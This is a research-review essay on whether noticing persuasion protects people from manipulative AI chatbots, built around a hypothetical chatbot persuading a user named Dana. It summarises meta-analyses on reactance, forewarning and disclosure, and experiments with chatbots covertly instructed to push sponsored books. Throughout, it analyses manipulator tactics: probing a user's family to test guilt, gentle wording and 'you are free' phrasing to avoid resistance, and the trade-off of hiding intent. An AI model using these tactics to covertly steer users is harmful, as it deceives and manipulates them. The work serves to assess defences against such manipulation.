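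Researchers have since tried to describe the steps that the intertwined model leaves out. In a preliminary model from LMU Munich, people first judge how restricted they are, who is responsible, how much it matters to their goals and whether they can do anything about it. These judgements motivate a reaction, which can range from withdrawal to open opposition. If Dana closed the chat window, that would count as reactance in this model, even if she never typed an angry word. A manipulator would see only that she had gone, and couldn't tell whether she was offended or had to leave for work.

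Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a reason*, argue that the theory still lacks a general explanation of how reactance arises, and they borrow one from research on goals. When an action harms one goal, people tend to see it as a better way to reach another, so ice cream seems more enjoyable because it ruins a diet. By this reasoning, telling people about the harm can make the forbidden thing more tempting, while offering another way to get what they want should reduce reactance. The chatbot did something similar when it told Dana about the exemption for night journeys, which meant she could support the charge and still drive to work.

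### How much persuasion reactance removes

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) provides the most useful averages, combining 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Most of the tests behind its main result compared forceful wording, such as "you must", with milder wording, such as "you could".

| Relationship | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Forceful wording and reactance overall | .20 |
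| Forceful wording and anger | .21 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | .17 |
| Anger and persuasion | −.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −.18 |

Stressing gains rather than losses made almost no difference to reactance (*r* = −.02). *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's summary of the research, reports that reactance was stronger with text alone than with richer media such as video, and stronger when a message concerned something people do repeatedly. Both conditions apply to Dana, who is reading text about her daily drive.

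Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion forceful wording removes through reactance. The product is 0.20 × −0.23 = −0.046 for anger and 0.20 × −0.18 = −0.036 for negative thoughts. The larger product is an *r* of about −.05, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Dana's 100-point scale has a standard deviation of 20, so that is 2 points, and a message that would have raised her support by 8 points would raise it by 6.

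Only the first link in this calculation is known to be causal, because researchers can randomly assign people to read forceful or gentle wording but can't assign them to be angry. Someone who already dislikes flossing may get annoyed at a message about flossing and ignore it for the same reason, in which case anger explains less of the failure than the correlation suggests. On the other hand, a few rating scales measure anger imperfectly, which would make the true link stronger than −.23. The product also leaves out other effects of forceful wording, such as the clarity of an order, which may offset some of the persuasion lost to anger.

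More importantly, the comparison is between two messages, so it can't show that the forceful one did worse than no message at all. The correlations show only that people with more reactance were less persuaded, although *Ditch the directives* describes forceful language as driving people to do the opposite of what a message asks. Reactance can reduce a message's effect without reversing it. Rode, Dent and Ditto draw this distinction in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (2022), where they report that pooled studies give no evidence of backfire.

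A second meta-analysis, *Words that trigger* by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), covers 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. It supports the same sequence, in which threatening language leads to perceived threat, then reactance, then weaker persuasion. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link from reactance to weaker persuasion was consistent but weak, and about the same whether researchers had measured anger or negative thoughts. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent results would be.

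Ma and colleagues also found that results varied widely between studies, partly with the age and gender of the participants. A small average may therefore hide a large effect on some people. The number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Adding a second "must" or an exclamation mark doesn't reliably provoke a stronger reaction, and it is hard to know beforehand which wording will. A manipulator who wanted to stay just below the point at which a person objects could not find that point by counting forceful words.

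### Open commands and hidden tactics

Participants in these experiments usually know what the message is meant to get them to do. They react against a leaflet that orders them to floss even though its purpose is obvious. The 2-point loss therefore estimates the effect of bossy wording rather than the effect of detecting a tactic. If Dana's chatbot had written "You must support the charge", she could have felt reactance without detecting any tactic, because none would have been hidden.

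People can also detect persuasion without feeling reactance. Suppose Dana realises that the chatbot asked about her children to find out whether guilt would work. She may give its next argument less weight without feeling that it has limited her choices. Fransen and colleagues treat threats to freedom and concern about deception as separate motives for resistance. They propose that people who fear deception contest the message, its source or its tactics, and then discount the message to avoid reconsidering their beliefs. People who feel their freedom is threatened may also contest the message, but they reassert their own position too and may come to value it more.

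This difference matters to a manipulator deciding whether to try, because discounting can at most cancel a message's effect, while reactance can make the message backfire. If people who detect a tactic mostly respond by calmly discounting the message, a manipulator who fails loses little beyond the opportunity and some trust.

How often each response occurs is unclear. Fransen and colleagues knew of no research that had tested which motives lead to which kinds of resistance. Some evidence connects noticing persuasion with reactance. Reynolds-Tylus describes a study in which Moyer-Gusé and Nabi showed students either a drama or a non-narrative programme about unplanned teenage pregnancy. Students who watched the drama perceived less intent to persuade. Those who perceived more intent tended to show more reactance, and those with more reactance had weaker intentions to practise safer sex, immediately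 and two weeks later. But the programmes differed in other ways besides how obvious their purpose was, and a student who disliked being lectured may have reported both intent and irritation. Experiments that warn people about a message's purpose test the connection better.

People may even show something like reactance without noticing what triggered it. In a study by Chartrand, Dalton and Fitzsimons, participants saw the name of someone in their lives too briefly to notice it. When that person was controlling, participants solved fewer anagrams if the person wanted them to work hard than if the person wanted them to have fun. Many striking results from this kind of research have failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely on this one. If it is right, though, hiding a tactic does not always prevent the reaction.

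The theory weakens the protective argument, because reactance occurs only when a freedom is threatened, and many useful probes don't threaten one. If a manipulator asks Dana "Do you have children?", she is still free to vote, drive and believe as she pleases. At most, the question intrudes on her freedom to keep her family life private, and she can decline to answer.

Some probes may reduce reactance. Reynolds-Tylus reports two studies in which people felt less threat when a message let them choose. In one, by Shen, a message about skin cancer suggested either one precaution or two, and the choice reduced threat most when the wording was controlling. In the other, people who could pick from five ways of saving energy or water felt less threat than people told to adopt all five. Neither study was about manipulation, but the technique would suit a manipulator. If the chatbot asks Dana whether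 she would rather talk about costs, air quality or night buses, it gives her a choice and learns from her answer what she cares about.

### Who reacts most

Some people bristle at almost any instruction. Researchers measure this tendency, called trait reactance, mostly with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale. *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media* lists items from it, including "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" and "I find contradicting others stimulating". People with high scores perceive more threat in the same message and are harder to persuade. Fransen and colleagues add that younger people show more reactance than older people. Researchers disagree about whether the scale measures one tendency or several.

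People also differ in what they see as a threat. In research by Jonas and colleagues, people who saw themselves mainly as independent individuals reacted more when asked to lend someone their own business car, while people who saw themselves mainly as members of a group reacted more when their branch was asked to lend its cars to another branch. A manipulator therefore needs to know which freedoms a person cares about and how touchy she is in general. Therapists have a similar problem when they decide how directive to be with a client.

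This variation supports the protective argument in one respect, because a manipulator who doesn't know a person can't tell in advance what they will object to. But it can avoid much of the problem by using gentle wording with everybody. Gentle wording should work almost as well as an order on people who wouldn't have minded one, and it avoids provoking those who would. The manipulator needs to learn about trait reactance only if pressure works better than politeness on some people and it wants to find them.

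In a study by Laurin and colleagues, only people with mental capacity to spare formed a negative attitude to a restriction, while the others justified it. Mentally busy people are also slower to suspect a flatterer's motive, so a conversation that keeps Dana occupied might weaken both her ability to notice persuasion and her reactance to it.

### Telling people they are free to refuse

A persuader can also try to restore the threatened freedom, commonly by ending the message with a few sentences such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Miller and colleagues found that students who read an ending like this after a message about exercise felt less threatened than students who read a neutral one. Bessarabova and colleagues found that it helped after a forceful message about recycling but made no difference after a mild one, perhaps because the mild message posed little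 threat to begin with. Quick and colleagues found no benefit in radio advertisements for organ donation. Their ending had fewer than 10 words, compared with more than 50 in the earlier studies, so it may have been too short, or listeners may have missed it.

The evidence is more favourable for requests. In the "but you are free" technique, the persuader asks for something directly and adds that the other person is free to refuse. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) summarises an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found such requests less threatening than plain or polite ones, and complied with them more often. An earlier meta-analysis by Carpenter (2013) found that the technique raised compliance in most settings, though less so when people did not have to decide at once.

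The phrase is usually true. Dana was free to vote as she liked whether or not the chatbot said so. That makes the phrase hard to object to, even when the persuader uses it only because it works. It also takes almost no effort to add, so reactance is a weak defence against a manipulator who has read the research. The phrase would help less if Dana had caught the chatbot in a lie, because telling her she is free to decide doesn't make her trust the chatbot.

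### When the persuader is a chatbot

Cox and colleagues tested reactance to chatbots. They asked 158 Americans to imagine intending to do something that went against advice they had decided to follow, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. Participants told a chatbot about the intention, and it replied in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what they should and should not do. The polite one made suggestions. The third seemed to let its disapproval slip, with an "um" or a half-finished criticism, and then corrected itself. Each participant saw one style in two scenarios and rated the replies from 1 to 7.

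| Style of reply | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Disapproval that slips out | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot caused the least anger and seemed the most persuasive, although participants found it rather boring. The gap in anger between the direct and polite styles was 0.7 standard deviations, larger than Li and Shi's average of about 0.4. A reply that opposes what someone has just said they will do may provoke more anger than a leaflet does. Still, even the direct chatbot's anger score was well below the middle of the scale, perhaps because participants had only imagined wanting the burger. Participants also rated how persuasive the replies were, and those ratings don't show whether the replies would change what they did.

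The third style is the most interesting for detection because it seems to reveal what the chatbot really thinks. Cox and colleagues expected it to be the most persuasive, but participants felt about as threatened by it as by the direct style. This suggests that people can react to a demand they only partly see, although the replies also contained plain criticism, which would annoy people in any style.

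It is unclear whether people show more reactance to a persuader that seems human. Steindl and colleagues describe research on energy saving in which controlling advice aroused more reactance when it came with a picture or film of a robot than as text alone. Cox and colleagues cite a study of dietary advice that found the opposite: commands provoked more reactance when they came from a text interface than from an expressive robot. Li and Shi's finding about text agrees with the second study, but it concerns the medium in general, not chatbots.

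People seem to argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies, which were meant to move participants towards the opposite view. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

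Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little chance of changing an AI's, so they have less motive to argue with one. They then miss the chance to strengthen their own views by finding reasons for them. Further experiments support this. The AI's advantage shrank when participants learned that it was open to persuasion, and when they had an explicit goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when they read a message that nobody could reply to.

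So people may resist an AI less without trusting it more or failing to notice its aim. But this is not evidence that an AI arouses less reactance. Tomaino's participants argued with humans because they hoped to win, whereas reactance makes people argue because they feel pushed. The example topic also matters little to most people. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research showing that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues. Someone with strong views may object to a chatbot even if she has no hope of persuading it.

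Silence both helps and hinders an AI that has to learn by trial and error. If Dana had thought it pointless to argue with a machine, she might have been easier to persuade, but the chatbot would have had less information for choosing its next message.

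## How much an influence attempt loses when people are warned of it

If a line above the chat window had told Dana that the campaign group built the chatbot to win her over, she would have known its purpose without having to work it out. Researchers can use warnings and labels like this to make people aware of a persuasion attempt. They choose at random who gets the warning and give everyone the same persuasive message, so a difference between the groups comes from the warning and not from some people being more likely to notice persuasion.

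The difference between warned and unwarned groups may understate how much influence a persuader loses by being noticed, because some people ignore a warning and others notice the attempt without one. If a share *w* of warned people and a share *u* of unwarned people notice, and noticing reduces the message's effect on each of them by *L* points, the groups will differ by *L*(*w* − *u*). If *w* is 80 per cent and *u* is 20 per cent, a 3-point difference means that noticing reduces the effect by 5 points. But warnings may also exaggerate what happens when people notice by themselves. A warning comes from someone who seems to know, whereas a person's own suspicion might be a hunch they soon drop, and warnings often arrive early enough for people to prepare.

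### Warnings before a message

Forewarning means telling people in advance that a message is meant to persuade them. Psychologists also use the word for announcing a message's topic and position, since people who hear that a speaker will argue against their view can guess that the speaker wants to change it. In two early experiments, reported in *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion* (1977), Petty and Cacioppo told students what an upcoming appeal would argue and had them write down their thoughts while they waited.

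*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports that the warned students ended up about three quarters of a standard deviation further from the speaker's position than students who received neither warning nor appeal. This is a large, true boomerang, equivalent to 15 points on Dana's scale. But the two comparisons involved only 120 and 45 people. The students had also been writing down their thoughts, so the result shows what a warning does to people who then think about the subject.

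The usual effect is milder. Wood and Quinn pooled 17 experiments that compared warned and unwarned people after both had received the same message. Warned people were less persuaded, by *d* = 0.38 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48). In seven experiments that also included people who had received no message, warned people were still more favourable to the message's position than that group, by *d* = 0.21, so the warning weakened the message but did not cancel it.

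Adding the two figures suggests that an unwarned audience would have moved by about 0.59, so the warning removed roughly 64 per cent of the effect. If Dana's 8-point gain shrank by the same proportion, she would still gain about 3 points. This estimate is crude because the two averages come from different sets of experiments. Some experiments made both comparisons, and the same arithmetic gives losses of 39 per cent for Fukada, 34 per cent for Hass and Grady, and 70 per cent for Romero and colleagues. In Hollander's experiment, warned participants were persuaded slightly more than unwarned ones. The participants were college freshmen, and the topic was joining the Peace Corps, which few of them cared about.

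The 0.21 estimate is also less certain than it looks. When Wood and Quinn allowed for real differences between experiments, the interval around it ran from −0.15 to 0.61, so a typical warned audience may not change its views at all.

### Why some warnings work much better than others

Wood and Quinn also measured attitudes after the warning but before the message. In the table below, a positive number means warned people were closer to the message's position than the comparison group was, and a negative number means they were further from it.

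| Condition | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| All main experiments | +0.37 | −0.38 |
| The topic affects people soon | −0.31 | −0.92 |
| The topic affects them little or much later | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| People write down their thoughts first | −0.02 | −0.64 |
| Something distracts them first | +0.60 | +0.20 |

The largest contrast in the second column is between topics that matter to people and topics that don't. In several of these experiments, researchers told students about a new university policy, such as compulsory final-year examinations, and said it would start either soon or years later. A warning made students resist strongly if the policy would start soon, but hardly at all if it would start years later. Two experiments by Chen and colleagues, with only 10 and 20 people per group, produced effects of −2.3 and −2.7, which inflate the average. Without them it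 would be roughly −0.6, which is still large.

People distracted by an unrelated task between the warning and the message were no more resistant than people who received no warning (the +0.20 is not reliably different from zero). So a warning seems to work mainly by prompting people to rehearse their own case, and it fails when they have no reason or no opportunity to do so. This fits the earlier finding that busy people are slow to suspect a flatterer. It also suggests that a warning may not protect someone who then has to keep up with a fast conversation.

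Having time between the warning and the message doesn't by itself help people resist much, because people who don't care about a subject won't spend ten minutes preparing to argue about it. When the topic did matter to them, a delay of 2 to 10 minutes increased resistance by a further 0.34 in the three experiments that tested it. One of these, *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence* (Hass and Grady, 1975), warned people either ten minutes ahead or just before the message. The warning told them either the speaker's topic and position, the speaker's intent to persuade, or only the topic. Learning of the intent made people harder to persuade. Hass and Grady thought that this kind of warning makes people resistant whatever the topic, so they don't need to prepare arguments.

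That explanation resembles reactance, and it predicts that a warning should work best when it openly declares an intent to persuade. Wood and Quinn did not find this. Resistance after the message was 0.45 when the warning mentioned only intent, 0.42 when it mentioned only topic and position, and 0.39 when it mentioned all three. They considered this evidence against reactance, but not decisive, because few of the experiments had measured whether people felt their freedom was threatened. Fukada measured something close to this and found that warned people worried more about having their opinions manipulated.

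### Agreeing in advance

The +0.37 in the first column is odd because people who had just heard that somebody was about to argue against their view moved towards the opposing view before hearing any arguments.

McGuire and Millman proposed in 1965 that people move toward a speaker's view before hearing the message to protect their self-esteem. Someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by deciding that she half agreed all along. Cialdini and colleagues suggested instead that people move to the middle of the scale to look reasonable. People who hear only the topic could still move to the middle, but they couldn't agree in advance with a position they don't know. In three experiments that announced only the topic, people barely moved (0.11, not reliably different from zero), which favours McGuire and Millman.

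Other results support this. People shifted by 0.71 when they expected an expert and not at all when they expected someone like themselves. They shifted by 0.88 when they heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive, compared with 0.34 when only the experimenter said it was. These features tended to occur in the same experiments, so it is hard to say which of them caused the larger shifts. Appearances do seem to matter when people are about to discuss an unimportant topic with someone who disagrees, as two experiments found a shift of 0.87 in that situation.

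The shift doesn't last. When the experimenter announced that the message had been cancelled, people returned to about where they would have been otherwise. McGuire and Millman found a shift of 0.24 before the message and no difference after it. A manipulator could therefore benefit from the shift only by getting a commitment before the argument begins, for instance by asking Dana to sign a petition. The shift also suggests that warnings about AI should be worded carefully. A notice that describes a chatbot as almost impossible to resist might lead people to give in early on subjects they don't much care about, although these experiments didn't test that.

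### Labels on paid content

Advertising researchers have measured the effect of noticing persuasion more often than researchers in any other field. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (2020), by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, combines 473 estimates of the effects of labels revealing that a company has paid for an article, a blog post or a product's appearance in a film.

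| Effect of disclosure on | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | .26 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | .26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | .11 |
| Credibility | −.13 |
| Attitude to the brand | −.11 |
| Intention to buy or act | −.02 (not significant) |

A correlation of −.11 is a *d* of about 0.22, or just over 4 points on Dana's scale. The effect on intentions is about a fifth of that, and the estimate is based on far more people, about 137,600 across 19 data sets. Disclosure therefore makes people think a little less of a brand without detectably changing what they plan to do, which might not bother an advertiser who mainly wants sales.

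These averages include people who never saw the label. The effect on brand attitude was smaller in samples where everybody had noticed it (−.08) than in other samples (−.11). That comparison is based on 11 estimates and the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the average effect is small only because many people overlook labels.

A second meta-analysis by Eisend and Tarrahi, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), found that people who use their knowledge of persuasion mostly do more to cope with persuasion attempts and judge the marketer less favourably. The results varied considerably between studies. This may be partly because shoppers sometimes use that knowledge to get what they want from a salesperson, as Kirmani and Campbell found.

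### Warning people about a persuasive AI

In the experiment closest to Dana's situation, 3,208 Americans talked to a language model meant to change their political views (Orchinik and Rand, 2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*).

In the first of two studies, 1,992 people discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. They answered four questions about housing and zoning, and decided whether a $100 donation should go to a charity that opposes gentrification or one that favours mixed-use building. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or in a randomly chosen direction if their first answer was between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale. Every conversation lasted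 at least three exchanges.

Before discussing a question with an AI, some people read a short warning and others did not. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present only one side of an issue. It didn't say that this particular model would do so. In the second study, a third group read the same warning plus a statement that the AI had instructions to persuade them to agree, or to disagree, with the question.

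Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand found that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). In the second study, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matches the forewarning experiments, where extra detail about the message made no difference either. Dana would have learned which side the chatbot was on from its second message anyway.

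The estimate of one half is less certain than its interval suggests. In points, the pooled reduction was 2.1, while views in the control groups changed by an average of 8.4, which would make the loss about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics and studies differently, and the change in the control groups was very uneven, with an interval from 0.5 to 16 points. But some of the 8.4 points probably came from extreme answers moving back towards the middle, as in the DISARM experiment. If so, the warning removed more than a quarter of the model's own effect.

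Another doubt that applies to DISARM is that warned people may have wanted to look unpersuaded. The donation partly addresses this because it involved real money, but it was only one of five items in the first study's scale.

People's general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which is not a statistically significant change. So the warning seems to have made people wary of the conversation but not of AI in general. It isn't clear whether it made them more discerning, because Orchinik and Rand did not test whether warned people also ignored good advice from an AI. A warning that halves the effect of everything a chatbot tells Dana would also halve her chance of learning about the exemption for night journeys.

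The DISARM interface removed more of the change, 78 per cent, perhaps because it marked tactics throughout the conversation instead of warning people once.

### Cases where knowing changes little

Telling people that an AI wrote a message has much less effect than telling them that it is trying to persuade them. Gallegos and colleagues tested AI labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). People read a message about a public policy, with a label attributing it to an AI, a label attributing it to a human, or no label. The messages moved their views by 9.7 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 95 per cent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

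Other research on AI labels gives mixed results. In one experiment surveyed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, especially if the alternative was a human expert. In another, people thought a source was less competent when they knew it was an AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. A third found almost no penalty when the message suited the reader's personality. Much of the penalty therefore appears in people's ratings of the source or the message. Gallegos and colleagues measured how far people's views moved and found no penalty.

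In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella and colleagues (2025) tested warnings about a method, the matching of political advertisements to people's personalities. Matched advertisements still did better than mismatched ones after a warning, though the warning may have changed how people saw the advertisements in general.

*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) tested whether defaults, the options that take effect unless a person chooses otherwise, still influence people who are told about them. People filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out what medical care someone wants if she becomes too ill to decide. The form had one option already selected. Some people were told about the default beforehand, and others were told afterwards and could then change their answers.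 The default still influenced choices in both groups.

### Motive, timing and something to argue with

A few sentences about persuasion halved an AI's influence, while a label that nearly everyone believed had no effect. This is probably because the sentences revealed a motive, whereas the label only identified the source. A message that argues for a policy has an obvious aim whoever wrote it, so learning that the writer was a machine gives readers no new reason to think that it left something out.

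Advertising research supports this distinction. Eisend and colleagues separated recognising that something is an advertisement from understanding that it aims to persuade. In their model, understanding was associated with a worse attitude to the brand (−.33), while recognition alone had almost no association (−.02). Labels that stated the persuasive intent raised understanding about twice as much as labels that didn't. However, these are associations, not randomised comparisons, and the AI experiments also differed in other ways, with one set using conversations and the other a written message. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to show people the same message with a label about its author, a warning about its aim, both, or neither.

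Motive can't be the whole explanation, because Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a default might influence them. A default offers no argument to dispute. Someone who learns that a form was steering her towards one kind of care at the end of life still has to choose, and if she has no firm preference, the preselected option is as good as any. Similarly, someone who knows that an advertisement was fitted to her personality doesn't know how differently she would have felt about another version, so she can't tell how much to correct. Warnings seem to help most when people have knowledge or arguments of their own to set against the message. Dana, for example, has plenty about driving to work at night but fewer about the health effects of fine particles.

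Many probes also give the target nothing to rebut, so even if she notices one, she may respond much as she would have anyway, which would weaken the protective argument.

The timing of a disclosure also matters. In the advertising studies, disclosure after the content lowered attitudes to the brand by *r* = .35, compared with .05 at other times, and credibility by .42, compared with .01. People seem to mind more when they discover that they have already been taken in, and those who detect persuasion for themselves usually do so afterwards. If Dana works out at the end of a pleasant chat why the chatbot asked about her children, the damage may be greater than a notice at the start would have caused.

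But the loss of persuasion may also fade. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, examined what happens when people receive a message together with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source. They tend to be less persuaded immediately than they are later, as though they remembered the arguments but forgot the reason for doubting them. The increase was stronger when the arguments and the reason had both made a strong first impression, and when people learned the reason after the message, which are also the conditions under which disclosure reduces persuasion most at first. Orchinik and Rand and the DISARM team took their measurements right after the conversation, so their figures may show the protection at its strongest. A warning that makes people think through the subject should protect them for longer than one that only makes them distrust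 the speaker.

### Does noticing ever turn people the other way?

The best-known evidence for backfire concerns corrections of fact. In Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010), students read invented news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some versions included a correction. Conservatives who read the correction that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more convinced that it had them. A correction about the effect of tax cuts on government revenue had a similar effect, but one about stem-cell research, which challenged liberals, did not.

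Larger studies failed to find the backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose divisive topics, where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that reliably caused it. Guess and Coppock's experiments also cast doubt on the effect. Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, argued that poor measurement could explain many of the reported cases. If researchers measure a belief with a single badly worded question, people's answers will vary from one occasion to the next, and in a small subgroup some of that variation will look like backfire.

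All of this is only indirect evidence about what happens when people catch a manipulator. The forewarning experiments are more direct, and they contain some reversals. Of the seven comparisons between warned people and people who received no message, two were negative, both from experiments by Dean and colleagues, whose topics included the election of a candidate the participants disliked. Petty and Cacioppo's students reversed after writing down their thoughts. When people were warned of a message on an issue with immediate consequences for them, they moved away from the speaker's position by 0.31 before hearing it. In most of these cases, people cared about the outcome, knew which way the speaker would push and had time to think of objections, none of which required them to feel tricked.

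Reversal is therefore possible but unusual, and noticing an influence attempt usually weakens its effect without reversing it. In experiments where people learned of a persuasive aim, the effect shrank by between a quarter and four fifths. Half is a reasonable central guess for a message about which people have moderate feelings. For Dana, that reduces a gain of 8 points to 4, so the chatbot still gains from this conversation even if she is certain to notice.

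A few reversals wouldn't make the average effect negative. Suppose that among people who notice, a share *q* end up 4 points below where they started and the rest gain 4 points. The average change is then 4 − 8*q*, which is negative only if more than half of them reverse. The exception is subjects that affect people directly, where warnings reduced persuasion by between 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. Unwarned audiences in the forewarning experiments as a whole seem to have moved only 0.59 standard deviations, so on such subjects a persuader whose aim is known could easily end up with nothing, or slightly worse than nothing.

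## What a persuader gives up by hiding its intent

A manipulator who expects to be worse off if detected can try to hide its intent. Dana's chatbot could drop the guilt trip, sound impartial, or keep quiet about the charge until she complains about traffic. If hiding didn't make an approach less persuasive, every competent manipulator would hide, and people's resistance to what they notice would protect them only from clumsy ones. But if hiding makes an approach much weaker, people get some protection even from attempts they never notice, because the manipulator uses a weaker approach to avoid being noticed.

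Suppose a message that doesn't hide its aim would raise Dana's support by 8 points if she didn't notice the aim, and a hidden version keeps a share *h* of that effect. Hiding then gives up 8(1 − *h*) points, or 4.8 points if *h* is 0.4. Experiments with warnings suggest that noticing roughly halves the effect. If it halved the effect exactly and Dana were certain to notice the plain version, the chatbot would lose only 4 points by not hiding. In that case, the chatbot should hide its aim only if detection would harm it beyond this one conversation.

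### A chatbot with books to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured *h* most directly, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and told them they would receive it. Software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

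Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot came in four versions:

- The placement chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- The unrestrained chatbot had instructions to persuade people to pick sponsored books.
- The labelled chatbot had the same instructions, but people read a warning that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
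- The hidden chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice any bias.

The aim of the unrestrained version was also covert, since nobody told people about the promotion, but there was no effort to make it look impartial.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | When it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | January 2026 |
| Placement chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | January 2026 |
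| Unrestrained chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | January 2026 |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 35.1% | February 2026 |
| Hidden chatbot | 40.7% | 9.5% | February 2026 |

Persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over placement when the chatbot was unrestrained, and by 13.9 points when it hid its intent. Hiding its intent therefore lost the chatbot 20.5 points, or about 60 per cent of the gain, so *h* is about 0.4. The five models did not differ reliably in any version.

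Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking people afterwards whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's accuracy score was the proportion of those books that really were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Most low scores came from people who had noticed nothing. With the unrestrained chatbot, 22.3 per cent of people reported bias, and 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. With the chatbot that hid its intent, 14.6 per cent reported bias, and 68 per cent of the books they named were sponsored.

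So for every 100 shoppers, hiding kept about 8 from noticing anything but lost the seller about 20 sponsored choices, or 2.7 for each detection avoided. The 61.2 per cent already includes whatever the unrestrained chatbot lost when people saw through it, so a seller who cared only about that day's sales had no reason to hide. Hiding would pay only if the seller lost more than 2.7 later sales for each shopper who noticed, for instance because the shopper left for good or told friends.

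In this shop, the chatbot that admitted its purpose was more persuasive than the one that concealed it. Customers of the labelled chatbot saw both a warning and a label, yet they chose sponsored items 14.8 percentage points more often than customers of the hidden chatbot.

The comparison between the unrestrained and hidden chatbots calls for some caution because it is not strictly randomised. The two conditions come from separate studies, run about two weeks apart. Each study randomly assigned people to versions, but which study they joined was not random. Still, both studies used the same platform and recruited people in the same way, and two weeks is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. The comparison between the labelled and hidden chatbots does not have this problem, because both ran in February.

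It is less certain that the label has only a small effect. Disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance, but the standard errors are also consistent with a true loss of about 12 points, or a third of the gain over placement. That would be closer to the political experiments by Orchinik and Rand, where warnings had a clearer effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Shoppers may have less to argue with, because someone who knows that a chatbot wants to sell her a particular thriller still doesn't know whether she would enjoy it.

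Accuracy was also surprisingly low among people who could see the labels, at only 35.1 per cent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the way the chatbot talked about the book. Alternatively, some shoppers may not have counted an honestly labelled promotion as bias when they answered the question.

### What the chatbot stopped doing when it hid

A persuader that hides its intent has to give up any tactic that would look suspicious. To find out which tactics those were, Salvi and colleagues defined 11 tactics and compared how often the chatbot used each one for sponsored books and for other books.

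The unrestrained chatbot promoted sponsored books in obvious ways. It used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and wrote 67 more words about each. It also made the alternatives less appealing by attaching warnings to them or describing them flatly. It rarely told outright lies.

They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much each tactic contributed to the difference between the unrestrained and hidden chatbots. The analysis multiplies the change in a tactic by the estimated rise in sponsored choices as the chatbot goes from treating all books alike to using the tactic on one kind only.

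| Tactic | Gap between sponsored and other books, unrestrained | Gap when hidden | Link to sponsored choices | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat descriptions of other books | 42 points | 8 points | 18.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Tying a book to the shopper's tastes | 65 points | 33 points | 11.8 points | 3.8 points |
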